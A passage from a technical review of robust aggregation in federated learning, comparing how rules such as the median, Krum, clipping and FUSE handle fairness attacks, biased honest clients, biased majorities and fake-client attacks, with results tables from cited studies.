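Kasyap and colleagues also tried this attack, with one malicious client out of ten on Adult. Under FedAvg the parity gap was 0.371, the same as without an attack. Meerza and Liu had twice the share of malicious clients and divided the data unevenly, which may account for the difference. The attack's success in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict how dangerous it would be in another.

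Both studies report the accuracy of the global model, not of the attacker's own model. In *Fairis*, the mild attack on Taiwan Credit described earlier lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by only about half a percentage point, but on Adult even the mildest attack lowered it by almost 6 points. A server with test data might therefore catch some attackers whose effect on the global model's accuracy is too small to notice.

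### Attacking accuracy and fairness together

The attackers in *GuardFed* try to make the model both less accurate and less fair. In one version every malicious client pursues both aims, and in the other they divide the work. These are the COMPAS and Adult tests described earlier, with four malicious clients among the 20 in each round. Of the eight methods compared, only the median relies purely on how updates compare with each other. Its EODs were:

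| Dataset and split | No attack | Group labels swapped | Both aims, every attacker | Both aims, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, even | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.211 |
| COMPAS, uneven | 0.194 | 0.139 | 0.227 | 0.258 |
| Adult, even | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Adult, uneven | 0.065 | 0.133 | 0.065 | 0.018 |

The median protected accuracy well. On COMPAS, accuracy stayed above 65% under both versions of the combined attack, while with FedAvg it fell to between 52% and 56%. The median protected fairness less reliably, as the EOD rose on COMPAS under both versions but stayed low or fell on Adult. *GuardFed* concludes that existing defences can't withstand the combined attack, which is too strong for the median on Adult.

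The COMPAS results suggest that the median can protect accuracy from an attack without fully protecting fairness.

### An attack that distance rules caught

Some fairness attacks are easy to spot. The attacker in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, an anonymous and undated manuscript, tries to replace the global model with one that works well on some data and badly on the rest. Because the server averages the clients' updates, this takes an update much larger than an honest one. With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker must send a change of 10 to move the average by 1.

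One malicious client took part in every round. The table gives overall accuracy under attack, followed by the change that the attack made to the accuracy gap between the favoured and the harmed data, in percentage points:

| Task | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, accuracy for women reduced | 81.6% / +53.4 | 84.6% / −1.7 | 84.8% / +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, two categories favoured | 17.9% / +85.2 | 63.8% / +6.3 | 63.1% / +6.3 |

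On the census records, both rules almost completely blocked the attack. On the photographs, they prevented most of the unfairness, but accuracy was still well below the roughly 92% reached without an attack. The clients had similar data, which is the easiest condition for a distance rule. A third defence, which clips updates and adds noise, did not work on the photographs, where the accuracy gap grew by 85.3 points.

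Kasyap and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier attack, from *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023), arguing that attacks which manipulate the training data are easier to detect because the resulting models also predict poorly. Distance rules seem to work best against attackers that want a drastic change quickly, and worst against those that accept a smaller gap so that their updates look ordinary.

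### Clients that are biased without meaning to be

Unlike these attackers, a prejudiced bank isn't trying to hide, so its update might stand out more to a filter. But it also isn't trying to be as unfair as possible, and it trains in the usual way on mostly sound records, so its update may look more ordinary than an attacker's. The attack experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

Among these studies, *GuardFed* has the test closest to an unintentional error, in which malicious clients only swapped the group labels in their records. The swap was deliberate, but the clients then trained normally, as a bank would if its records listed applicants under the wrong group. On evenly divided Adult records, the EOD rose from 0.018 to 0.216 under FedAvg but only from 0.028 to 0.072 under the median. The median also limited the damage on both versions of COMPAS. On unevenly divided Adult records,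 it did worse than FedAvg, with an EOD of 0.133 against 0.082. These results are moderately encouraging for robust rules, but swapping every label is a much cruder error than a history of refusing some creditworthy women.

The runs without attackers also test whether robust rules remove ordinary bias, because the records themselves are biased. Rules that do so should produce fairer models than FedAvg even when every client is honest. In ten such comparisons from Kasyap and colleagues and *GuardFed*, the median had a larger gap than FedAvg in eight, usually by a small amount. Krum's results varied more, since its fairness depends heavily on which clients it picks. It reduced the parity gap from 0.371 to 0.267 on Adult and from 0.108 to 0.023 on Default, with some loss of accuracy, but increased it from 0.003 to 0.021 on Law.

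These comparisons are seriously limited because in most of them the researchers divided the records at random or nearly so, which gave every client much the same bias and left no biased minority for a filter to find. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give prejudiced records to a known minority of honest clients and fair records to the rest, then compare the gap between groups with and without a filter.

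Malkani comes closer to real conditions by using data from actual hospitals instead of artificial partitions. Most of the robust rules that ignore client size gave the least influence to the hospital with the most unusual updates, even when no hospital was attacking. In a four-hospital study of heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, which held 6% of the records. In studies of breast cancer and skin lesions, it tended to be one of the larger ones. Distance rules therefore respond to real differences between honest institutions. But Malkani measured differences in data and accuracy, not prejudice, so the results don't show whether a hospital that treats men and women unequally would stand out. Touat and Bouchenak, whom Malkani cites, observed demographic unfairness under robust aggregation, which suggests that these rules can add to the problem.

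*When the Server Steps In* avoids having to identify the biased client. Its method, EquFL, is meant for honest clients, and the server can use any aggregation rule $A$. The server then adds a corrective update $g_0$ of its own:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\big(\gamma\,g_0+A(g_1,\dots,g_m)\big)$$

Here $g_1,\dots,g_m$ are the clients' gradients, $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The server chooses $g_0$ to reduce a fairness gap on synthetic records. It designs these records so that training on them reproduces the global model's early progress. This could correct bias that no distance measure would reveal. But the synthetic records will probably inherit any prejudice in the clients' labels, and would then have the same problem as prejudiced root data.

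Even when a biased update stands out, its distance from the others doesn't reveal the cause, as with Bank 3's −0.30. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* argues this more generally. Suppose a filter accepts an honest client that is the only one to hold a certain kind of record. If the task were changed so that this client's labels were wrong, its data and training would stay the same, so it would send the same update. The filter would still accept it, although the update would now work against the goal of training. A filter that uses only updates therefore can't accept every honest client and reject every harmful one.

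## How often are honest minority clients rejected?

In published tests, filters reject honest minority clients at rates from almost zero to more than 90%. The rate depends on the filtering rule, the attack and the assumed number of attackers. Most of these tests define a minority client by its high loss or unusual data, and few examine what happens to the people those data describe.

### When an honest update is as long as an attacker's

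False rejection is hardest to avoid when a federation is trying to help the clients its model serves badly. *FUSE* points out that in q-fair training, the server receives only a client's update multiplied by the client's loss to the power $q$, so it can't determine how much of the result's length comes from the loss. Suppose $q=2$ and the farm workers' bank has twice the loss of an ordinary bank. Fairness weighting then makes its update four times as long as it would be with an ordinary loss. An attacker with an ordinary loss can send the same vector by multiplying its own update by four.

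An attacker that sends an exact copy of the farm workers' bank's update does little damage, because the server only counts that update twice. In tests of such copying, accuracy stayed within one or two percentage points of its level without an attack. But if the server judges updates by length alone, an attacker can send an update of the same length in a harmful direction, and any cut-off short enough to exclude it also excludes the farm workers' bank.

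Clients could report their losses separately, but the extra number may leak information about their data, and an attacker could lie about it.

### Whom three filters reject

*FUSE* measured how often each filter rejected attackers and how often it rejected the two honest clients with the highest losses in the round. In each round, the server drew ten of 100 honest clients and also received four malicious updates, and it was given the number of attackers. The researchers ran seven attacks with five random seeds each and checked every tenth round of the first 300.

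They compared three filters. H-nobs discards the longest updates. BOBA, an older method, tests whether an update looks like a mixture of known classes, and FUSE adapts that idea to q-fair training. Each cell gives the share of high-loss honest updates rejected across all attacks, the same share under the worst attack, and the share of malicious updates rejected:

| Task | H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
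| Photographs | 35% / 91% / 63% | 0.3% / 2% / 27% | 0.2% / 1% / 99% |
| Handwritten digits | 36% / 92% / 61% | 6% / 22% / 37% | 2% / 6% / 96% |
| Letters and digits | 24% / 70% / 66% | 0% / 0% / 14% | 0% / 0% / 99.8% |
| News articles | 22% / 80% / 69% | 0% / 0% / 30% | 10% / 68% / 86% |

H-nobs always rejects four updates per round. On the photographs, it caught about 2.5 of the four attackers per round, so it also rejected about 1.5 honest clients. The two high-loss clients each faced a 35% chance of rejection and the other eight honest clients about 10%, compared with 15% for each if the mistakes had been spread evenly.

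On every task, H-nobs caught no attackers under at least one attack, so all four clients it rejected were honest. Rejecting four honest clients at random would have removed 40% of the high-loss clients, but H-nobs removed up to 92% under its worst attack. An attacker only has to keep its own updates short to cause this.

BOBA rejected few high-loss clients mainly because it rejected few clients at all. It assumes that mixture coefficients sum to one, but fairness weighting changes the sum. It rejected none of the attackers that reversed their updates or used Little Is Enough, an attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

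FUSE did much better, except on news articles under the Little Is Enough attack. On that task it caught 86% of the attackers overall, with all of them caught under the other six attacks and none under Little Is Enough. It also rejected 68% of the high-loss clients under Little Is Enough, though fairness weighting was meant to help these clients, and rejected none of them under the other attacks. Even with FUSE in place, Little Is Enough lowered accuracy on the news articles by 3.7 points, more than any other attack did.

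A fixed quota produces this pattern, because every attacker the filter misses costs an honest client its place. With four attackers, ten honest clients and a quota of four,

$$\text{share of honest clients rejected}=0.4\times(1-\text{share of attackers caught})$$

The researchers also put BOBA's test inside FUSE and ran both versions on handwritten digits. Under one attack, BOBA's test caught 56% of the attackers and rejected 18% of the honest clients, while FUSE's own test caught every attacker and rejected no honest clients. When the attackers reversed their updates, BOBA's test caught 92% of them and rejected 3% of the honest clients, while FUSE's caught 58% and rejected 17%. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell which test will reject fewer honest clients.

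The audit probably understates how much all three filters penalize honest clients over a full training run. Early in training, honest clients' losses are still close together, so fairness weighting scales up their updates by similar amounts. Under FUSE, the high-loss clients kept almost 100% of their fairness weight on the photographs in the first 300 rounds, but 95% over the full run. The figure fell from 98% to 94% on handwritten digits but rose slightly on news articles.

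### Expecting too many attackers

In the audit the server knew the number of attackers, which a real server seldom does. *FUSE* tests what happens when the server always rejects four clients but faces fewer attackers. The table is for handwritten digits, with ten honest clients per round. The ranges cover the seven attacks:

| Actual attackers | Honest clients rejected | Fairness weight kept by the high-loss fifth | Lowest accuracy |
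|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–17% | 84–100% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 10–20% | 84–96% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 20–31% | 73–85% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 30–35% | 69–75% | 93.6% |
| 0 | 40% | 61% | 93.9% |

The server rejects four of the ten clients in every round, so it rejects at least three honest clients when there is one attacker and four when there are none. Accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake, because six honest updates probably point in much the same direction as ten when the server draws a new group of clients each round and many clients hold each kind of digit.

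*FUSE* concludes that overstating the number of attackers reduces fairness rather than accuracy. But on the photographs, rejecting four clients when there were no attackers lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 79.7%. On handwritten digits, leaving out honest clients was unfair to them, but it didn't cause the kind of unfairness that q-FFL measures, because no group of clients ended up with a noticeably worse model. The worst-served tenth of clients had an accuracy of 89.2%, almost the same as without any rejections. The high-loss clients kept 61% of their weight, about what they would have kept if the server had rejected four clients at random.

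If a federation has only one farm workers' bank and the server rejects it, no other client can supply the same information.

Setting the expected number of attackers too high can still protect accuracy. When the server was set to expect two attackers and faced four, the lowest accuracy fell to 81.9%. When it was set to expect six, accuracy was 92.9%. An operator who watches only accuracy will therefore choose a high rejection quota, and the server will reject more honest clients.

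An alternative to the quota is to reject only updates that score more than three median absolute deviations above the median. When there were no attackers, this rule rejected between 2.8% and 5.7% of honest clients, compared with 40% under the quota. But it rejected only 71% to 79% of attackers, compared with 88% to 97% under the quota. That trade-off seems good for a handful of banks that know one another, but it may not be for an app that anyone can join.

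### A large minority and a single attacker

The clients in that audit stood out because of their losses. In *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Learning*, Khandpur Singh instead built minority clients from demographic groups and counted how often a distance filter and the three clustering methods described earlier rejected them.

For the Adult income data there were 50 clients. Thirty held records of people who were not Black, 19 held records of Black people, and one was an attacker that relabelled Black people with low incomes as high earners. A test on Olympic athletes used 60 majority clients, 29 minority clients with South and South East Asian athletes, and one attacker. A test on bank marketing had the same numbers as Adult, with divorced people as the minority. Training lasted 100 epochs. The percentages below assume that every client sent one update per epoch:

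| Data | Minority updates | Distance filter | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN | Microaggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 1,900 | 183 (9.6%) | 131 (6.9%) | 126 (6.6%) | 102 (5.4%) |
| Athletes | 2,900 | 385 (13.3%) | 227 (7.8%) | 234 (8.1%) | 213 (7.3%) |
| Bank marketing | 1,900 | 271 (14.3%) | 172 (9.1%) | 164 (8.6%) | 158 (8.3%) |

The clustering methods made 28% to 45% fewer mistakes than the distance filter, but none came close to eliminating them. The single attacker sent at most 100 updates in each test, so even if the distance filter caught all of them on the Adult dataset, about two thirds of its rejections were mistakes.

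A server that accepted every update would have no false rejections, so these counts need to be read alongside the number of attacks each method stopped. The tests also used only one attacker, so they don't measure how the filters handle collusion.

The size of the minority matters even more. On Adult, 38% of the clients were minority clients, a large share that helps them under every rule, including the distance filter. In the earlier example of 20 banks, the quartile filter rejected all three farm workers' banks along with the attacker. Suppose instead that eight of the 20 banks serve farm workers and send about −0.30, eleven ordinary banks send about 0.06, and the attacker sends 0.90. The average is −0.04, so the farm workers' banks are about 0.26 from it and the ordinary banks about 0.10. More than a quarter of the banks are far from the average, so the upper limit rises to about 0.50,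 and the filter keeps all eight farm workers' banks and rejects only the attacker. A small minority would probably have fared much worse than the 10% to 14% in the table.

DBSCAN's settings also depend on the minority being large. On Adult, Khandpur Singh tried minimum counts of 5, 15 and 28. With a minimum of 28, the 19 minority clients could not form their own cluster, so the method would keep them only if their updates were close enough to the majority's.

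The minority clients also share many records. Nineteen clients with 1,500 records each need 28,500 records, but Adult contains only 4,228 Black people, so each person must appear almost seven times on average. In the other two datasets, 7,851 athletes fill 43,500 places and 5,207 divorced people fill 28,500. Clients with so much overlap will send unusually similar updates, which makes a minority cluster easier to find than it would be among real clients. The tests support the modest claim that looking for clusters beats measuring distance from the average, but their percentages are a poor guide to results in a real federation.

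### What happens to the clients left out

A rejected client can still receive a good model if the rule accepts updates from similar clients, as in the test on handwritten digits. A better measure of harm than the rejection rate is how well the final model works for clients whose updates the rule tends to discard or down-weight.

*FUSE* gives some evidence from runs without attackers. On news articles, averaging every fairness-weighted update gave an accuracy of 81.5% overall and 69.0% for the worst-served tenth of clients. These figures fell to 72.7% and 56.9% with Krum, which uses one client's update per round, and to 66.8% and 46.5% with the median. Both rules therefore reduced accuracy more for the worst-served clients than for clients in general. The pattern was the same on photographs. On letters and digits, however, both rules did better than averaging, whose results varied enormously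 between runs.

Malkani shows that excluding a client can also hurt the clients that remain. In the heart-disease study, Cleveland held 41% of the training records of a four-hospital federation. Under rules that ignore client size, training without Cleveland lowered accuracy at the other three hospitals by 15 to 19 percentage points. When Cleveland took part as an attacker instead, accuracy was within three points of the level without it, so losing an honest partner hurt these hospitals far more than the attack that the rules were meant to stop. The result shows how much harm an exclusion can do, but Cleveland is a large client rather than a minority one, and excluding a hospital with 6% of the records would hurt the others less.

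The smallest hospital, in Switzerland, is more like the farm workers' bank, and most of the rules gave it the least influence. But it had only 16 test patients, so each patient changes its accuracy by about six percentage points. In the breast-cancer study, Malkani left Canada and Europe out of the comparison of worst-served regions because their test sets contained too few deaths. The clients most at risk from a filter often have too little test data to measure its effect on them.

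There is even less evidence about demographic groups. Touat and Bouchenak, cited by Malkani, observed unfairness under robust aggregation. We would expect this if robust rules discard or down-weight benign clients that hold many of a disadvantaged group's records, but it could also have other causes.

In Khandpur Singh's experiments on Adult with one local training step per epoch, replacing the distance filter with microaggregation raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.0% for Black people's records and from 93.1% to 95.9% for everyone else's. The gap narrowed from 3.0 to 2.0 points, but with two local steps it widened slightly, from 2.4 to 2.8. Fewer false rejections can't fully explain the gains in accuracy, since the majority clients gained almost as much as the minority ones. Microaggregation also trains a separate model for each cluster. The repeated records may have inflated all of these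 figures, because a person in the test data could also be in the training data.

### Rejecting an update or limiting its pull

Down-weighting seems less harsh than exclusion, since an honest client that looks suspicious still has some influence. In *centered clipping*, one form of down-weighting, the server shortens each update's distance from a reference point to at most a radius $\tau$, so a very distant update has no more influence than one at distance $\tau$.

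*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) makes the case against this. It shows that centered clipping can give biased results when there are outliers, and that it fails when clients' data differ greatly and a substantial share of the updates are outliers. Many small pulls in the same direction still add up. The alternative is to choose the combined update $z$ with a truncated loss, which in its standard form is

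$$\min_z\sum_k \min\!\left(\|u_k-z\|^2,\;\tau^2\right)$$

Beyond the radius the loss is flat, so a distant update has no pull at all. In effect, the rule excludes it.

Which is better for an honest minority depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose 16 ordinary banks send 0.06, three farm workers' banks send −0.30, and every attacker sends 0.90. The average of the 19 honest banks is 0.003. With a radius of 0.2, the rules give:

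| Attackers | Plain average | Centered clipping | Truncated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.312 | 0.148 | 0.060 |

The truncated loss always gives 0.060, the model the ordinary banks would have built without the farm workers' banks. Clipping comes closer to the honest average when there is at most one attacker. With four attackers the truncated loss is slightly closer, and with ten it is far closer. A federation that vets its members should therefore prefer clipping, while one that expects many attackers has a reason to exclude outlying updates, even though this also discards those of honest minorities.

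Down-weighting doesn't always leave a client with a meaningful share, either. In Malkani's tests, centered clipping reduced the influence of hospitals with unusual updates, just as the median did. Weighting clients by their number of records can make this worse. In the skin-lesion study, one centre has 53% of the images, so it outweighs the other five combined and the geometric median is that centre's own update. The other five have no influence, although the server hasn't formally rejected them.

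## What happens when the majority is biased?

In the skin-lesion study, the largest centre alone determined the result under the geometric median, a rule meant to protect against biased clients. If that centre's records are biased, the other five centres receive the full bias. Every method that compares clients only with one another carries this risk.

### Two worlds with the same messages

Suppose 100 banks each send a value for one parameter of a credit model. Fifty send $A$ and fifty send $B$. In one possible world, the banks that sent $A$ are fair and the others are biased, so the right answer is $A$. In another, it is the other way round and the right answer is $B$. The server receives the same 100 numbers in both worlds, so its rule returns the same result $z$ in both. Going from $A$ to $B$ by way of $z$ can't be shorter than going directly, so

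$$|z-A|+|z-B|\;\ge\;|A-B|$$

The two errors add up to at least $|A-B|$, so any rule is wrong by at least $|A-B|/2$ in at least one of the two worlds. If $A=0$ and $B=0.8$, the server minimizes its worst-case error by returning 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 in both worlds.

The argument also applies to whole updates, with distances between vectors in place of distances between numbers. It covers rules that make random choices too, because the same inequality holds for their average errors. Extra rounds of training don't help if the clients keep behaving in the same way, because each new message is the same in both worlds.

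With 51 biased banks instead of 50, the median is wrong by the full 0.8. A rule that followed the minority would get this case right but fail whenever the majority was unbiased. The server has to assume which group is unbiased, and it can't check that assumption from the messages it receives.

### Five banks, three of them biased

In the earlier example of five banks, two were biased and most robust rules gave good results. Now suppose that the third bank is biased too, and that the banks send 0, 0.05, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 for the weight on an applicant's sex:

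| Rule | Two biased banks (earlier example) | Three biased banks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Filter: drop values more than 0.5 from the median | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Krum, expecting one bad client | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Median or geometric median | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The filter now measures distance from a median of 0.8, so it discards the two fair banks and averages the three biased ones. A cut-off based on the median absolute deviation does the same. The plain average, which has no defence, is closer to the fair banks' values than the results of the filter, Krum or either median.

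Clipping only slows the bias down, even though it measures each update's distance from the current model and not from the other clients' updates. If every bank keeps pulling the weight towards its own value, the weight reaches 0.13 after one round and 0.21 after two, and it settles at about 0.72.

*FedASL*, the rule whose parity gap jumped in the first section's law-school example, shows the same reversal. It gives more weight to clients whose losses are close to the median loss. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* reports a simplified test in which FedASL gave three reliable clients a weight of 0.31 each and two unreliable ones almost nothing. When three of the five clients were unreliable, it gave those three 0.31 each and the reliable clients 0.04. Its parity gap was then 0.49, compared with 0.31 when everyone's data was used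 with no defence.

### Information from outside the majority

The two-worlds proof assumes the server has no information except what the clients send. A server with trusted data can tell the two worlds apart, which is why the bilevel method could keep the law-school gap small when most clients were unreliable.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, take this further and require only one reliably honest client. Their server holds a small trial dataset. For each client's gradient $g_i$, it calculates how much a step in that direction would reduce the loss $\hat f$ on the trial data:

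$$\theta_i=\hat f(w)-\hat f(w-\gamma g_i)$$

Here $w$ is the current model and $\gamma$ is the step size. The server weights each client in proportion to $\theta_i$ when $\theta_i$ is positive, and ignores any gradient that would raise the loss. Part of each client's weight carries over to the next round, so an honest client doesn't lose all its weight after one unlucky gradient.

The number of honest clients still affects how fast training converges. One term in the convergence guarantee grows with the ratio of all clients to honest ones, so it is 100 times as large when one client in 100 is honest as when all are. Another term shrinks as the trial dataset grows. However, the guarantee covers the loss and not fairness, so *Bant* would usually keep a prejudiced bank whose records are mostly sound.

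The server could also use prior knowledge to counter a biased majority. If it knows that a credit model should give no direct weight to sex, it can set that weight to zero without relying on the banks' updates. This wouldn't stop indirect discrimination through inputs such as a postcode.

### Why fewer than half can be too many

The proof above used two equal groups of clients, but when honest clients differ from one another, a smaller group of bad clients can create the same kind of doubt.

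Suppose the current weight on time in the job already fits the records of 80 ordinary banks best, and 20 other banks send updates that would lower it by 0.30. If the 20 serve farm workers, the best compromise for all 100 honest banks is a change of −0.06. If the 20 are attackers posing as farm workers' banks, the right change is zero. The server receives the same updates either way, so the change it makes will be off by at least 0.03 in at least one case.

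Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a general version of this. Let $\delta$ be the share of clients that may be bad, and let $\zeta^2$ be the largest allowed value of the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are cases in which its final model $\hat w$ satisfies

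$$\|\nabla f(\hat w)\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

where $f$ is the honest clients' average loss. The gradient would be zero at the best model, so its length shows how far training has fallen short. Doubling the spread of the honest gradients doubles the minimum length, and so does quadrupling the share of bad clients. With 20% bad clients, the minimum is about 22% of $\zeta$, however long training lasts.

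The limit can be avoided if one model can fit every honest client's records at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero as training approaches that model, and attackers become easier to resist. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model in this case if there are few enough bad clients. For the farm workers' banks, a large credit model might fit all the records if they list each applicant's occupation, because it could learn one pattern for seasonal workers and another for everyone else. If the records leave occupation out, applicants with identical records repay at different rates at different banks, so no model can fit them all.

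### Breakdown points

The *breakdown point* is the share of bad clients beyond which an aggregation rule can guarantee nothing. The classical limit is one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that it is lower when honest clients disagree more the further the model is from a good solution. They describe the disagreement with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

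$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|\nabla F_i-\nabla F_{\mathcal H}\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla F_{\mathcal H}\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients, $F_i$ is one client's loss and $F_{\mathcal H}$ is their average loss. $G$ covers disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the gradient. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are bad, a guarantee is possible only if

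$$\frac{f}{n}\;<\;\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

With $B^2=0$ this is the familiar half. With $B^2=1$ the limit is a third, with $B^2=2$ a quarter, and with $B^2=8$ a tenth.

The reason is that some fair clients may have little relevant data. Suppose that 40 of 100 banks lend almost entirely to men, so their records barely affect the model's weight on sex. Another 30 banks have fair records that pull the weight towards 0, and 30 have prejudiced records that pull it towards 0.8. Only 30% of the banks are biased, but they make up half of the banks with relevant records, so the server faces the two-worlds problem again. Among the 70 fair banks, 30 send a strong gradient and 40 send almost none, which gives $B^2=4/3$ and a limit of exactly 30% on the biased share. Allouah and colleagues' proof uses the same construction, with two opposed camps and a group between them whose losses are nearly flat.

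Guarantees weaken well before the limit. The theorem says that the smallest achievable error is proportional to $G^2$ times the factor $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$. For 100 clients, the factor is:

| Bad clients | $B^2=0$ | $B^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 33 |

Going from 20 to 30 bad clients roughly doubles the factor in the left-hand column and multiplies it by six in the other.

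An experiment on handwritten digits fits the theory. Each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers reversed their gradients. Allouah and colleagues tried Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, each after a step that mixes similar updates. Every rule failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, so four attackers were enough when ten clients were honest. The split was extreme, so a federation of similar banks should tolerate a larger share of attackers. Operators should still not rely on the median to withstand every share below half when clients differ.

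### When plain averaging does better

These limits apply to clients that can send any update. A prejudiced bank is much more restricted, because it trains as instructed on records with some wrong outcomes. Security researchers call deliberately corrupting the outcomes *label poisoning*. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary averaging can beat robust rules against label poisoning if the honest clients' data differ enough from one another.

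If a share $\delta$ of the clients have wrong labels, and the average of their gradients is at most $D$ from the honest average, they shift the plain average by at most $\delta D$. $D$ has no limit if a client can send any number, but it is bounded if clients only have wrong labels. Peng and colleagues prove this bound for a standard type of classifier and find the same in experiments with neural networks. A robust rule avoids the error $\delta D$ but can introduce a different one by ignoring honest minorities.

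Suppose six ordinary banks send 0.06, three farm workers' banks send −0.30, and a tenth bank is bad. The honest average is −0.06.

| The bad bank sends | Plain average | Its error | Median | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.024 | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 3.00 | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The average wins against a moderately wrong update and loses badly against an extreme one.

Peng and colleagues show that when clients differ enough, no aggregation rule can improve on averaging by more than a constant factor, whatever share of clients have wrong labels. They also tested *LFighter*, a defence against label poisoning that clusters clients' gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. It worked well only when clients had similar data. It also requires clients with correct labels to be the larger group, since otherwise the smaller cluster is the one to keep.

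The theorem is about overall error, not the gap between men and women. Averaging doesn't remove bias. If the banks are equally large and 60% of them share a bias, the average keeps about 60% of it, while the median may keep all of it.

### Narrow majorities

Robust rules can also let a narrow majority fully determine the result. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with an odd number of clients, where just over half hold the value 1 and the rest hold −1. The true average is close to zero, but Krum and both kinds of median return 1.

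An attacker can exploit the reliance on a majority without sending anything unusual. Suppose 11 ordinary banks each send an update of 0.06 and nine farm workers' banks each send −0.30. If five attackers copy a farm workers' bank, 14 of the 25 updates are −0.30, so the median drops from 0.06 to −0.30, while the plain average only moves from −0.10 to −0.14. No filter can identify the attackers, because their updates are identical to an honest bank's.

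Karimireddy and colleagues tested this *mimic* attack on handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients that held different digits and five attackers. The last column adds bucketing in random pairs:

| Rule | Accuracy | Accuracy with bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |

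When all clients had similar data, every rule stayed above 90%. Copying did little damage in the tests in *FUSE*, so its effect depends heavily on the rule. Plain averaging and centered clipping perform well because no single bloc of clients determines the whole result.

### A biased majority in a single round

Like the attackers in the earlier digit tests, biased clients can dominate a single round even if they are a minority overall. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are biased and the server picks ten at random. The chance that at least five of the ten are biased is

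$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{70}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}\;\approx\;13.8\%$$

so biased clients make up at least half of the group in about one round in seven. They form an outright majority in 3.9% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, there is a 98% chance that this happens at least once.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients a server should pick to avoid this. If $\beta$ is the share of bad clients in the federation and $\alpha$ is the share that the rule can tolerate in a round, it is enough to pick

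$$\hat n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}}$$

clients per round to stay within the limit in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $p$. For 1,000 rounds, 99% confidence and a rule that tolerates anything under half, this comes to about 25 clients per round if 10% of the federation is bad, 140 if 30% is, and 575 if 40% is. A federation with fewer clients than the formula requires can include everyone in every round. The formula is cautious, so somewhat smaller groups may also be safe.

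If differences among honest clients make the rule fail when a quarter of the group is bad, rather than half, the server needs far larger groups. If 30% of all clients are bad, no group is large enough. The calculation also assumes that the server picks clients at random. Phones charging at the same hour may belong to similar people, which makes a round with a disproportionate share of bad clients more likely.

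### Clients, records and fake accounts

"Most clients are unbiased" can refer to the number of clients or to the share of records they hold. Suppose nine small banks with fair records hold 100 loans each, and one large bank with prejudiced records holds 1,100. The large bank is 10% of the clients but holds 55% of the records. FedAvg weights banks by record count, so it gives the large bank more than half of the weight, while a median that counts banks equally ignores it. If the large bank is fair and the small ones are prejudiced, the median reproduces the small banks' prejudice.

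For group fairness, neither count may be the right one to use. The large bank might hold most of the loans but few of those to women, in which case the small banks have more data on how women repay. To check the assumption, an operator would need to know which clients hold relevant records about the group, and the server often can't find this out.

Attackers can also exploit record counts. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that attackers who mislabel data do more damage when they use more of it. Capping the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against them, even without a complicated aggregation rule. But a cap also reduces the influence of honest clients with many records.

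Counting clients equally invites the creation of fake clients, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares fake clients with compromised ones, which are real users' devices that an attacker has taken over. It assumes that a fake client costs $1 and a compromised one $100. In one test, the server clipped long updates and had about 3,400 real clients:

| Attackers | Share of all clients | Assumed cost | Loss of accuracy |
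|---|---|---|---|
| 179 fake clients | 5% | $179 | 1.4 points |
| 170 compromised clients | 5% | $17,000 | 3.0 points |
| 1,458 fake clients | 30% | $1,458 | 17.0 points |

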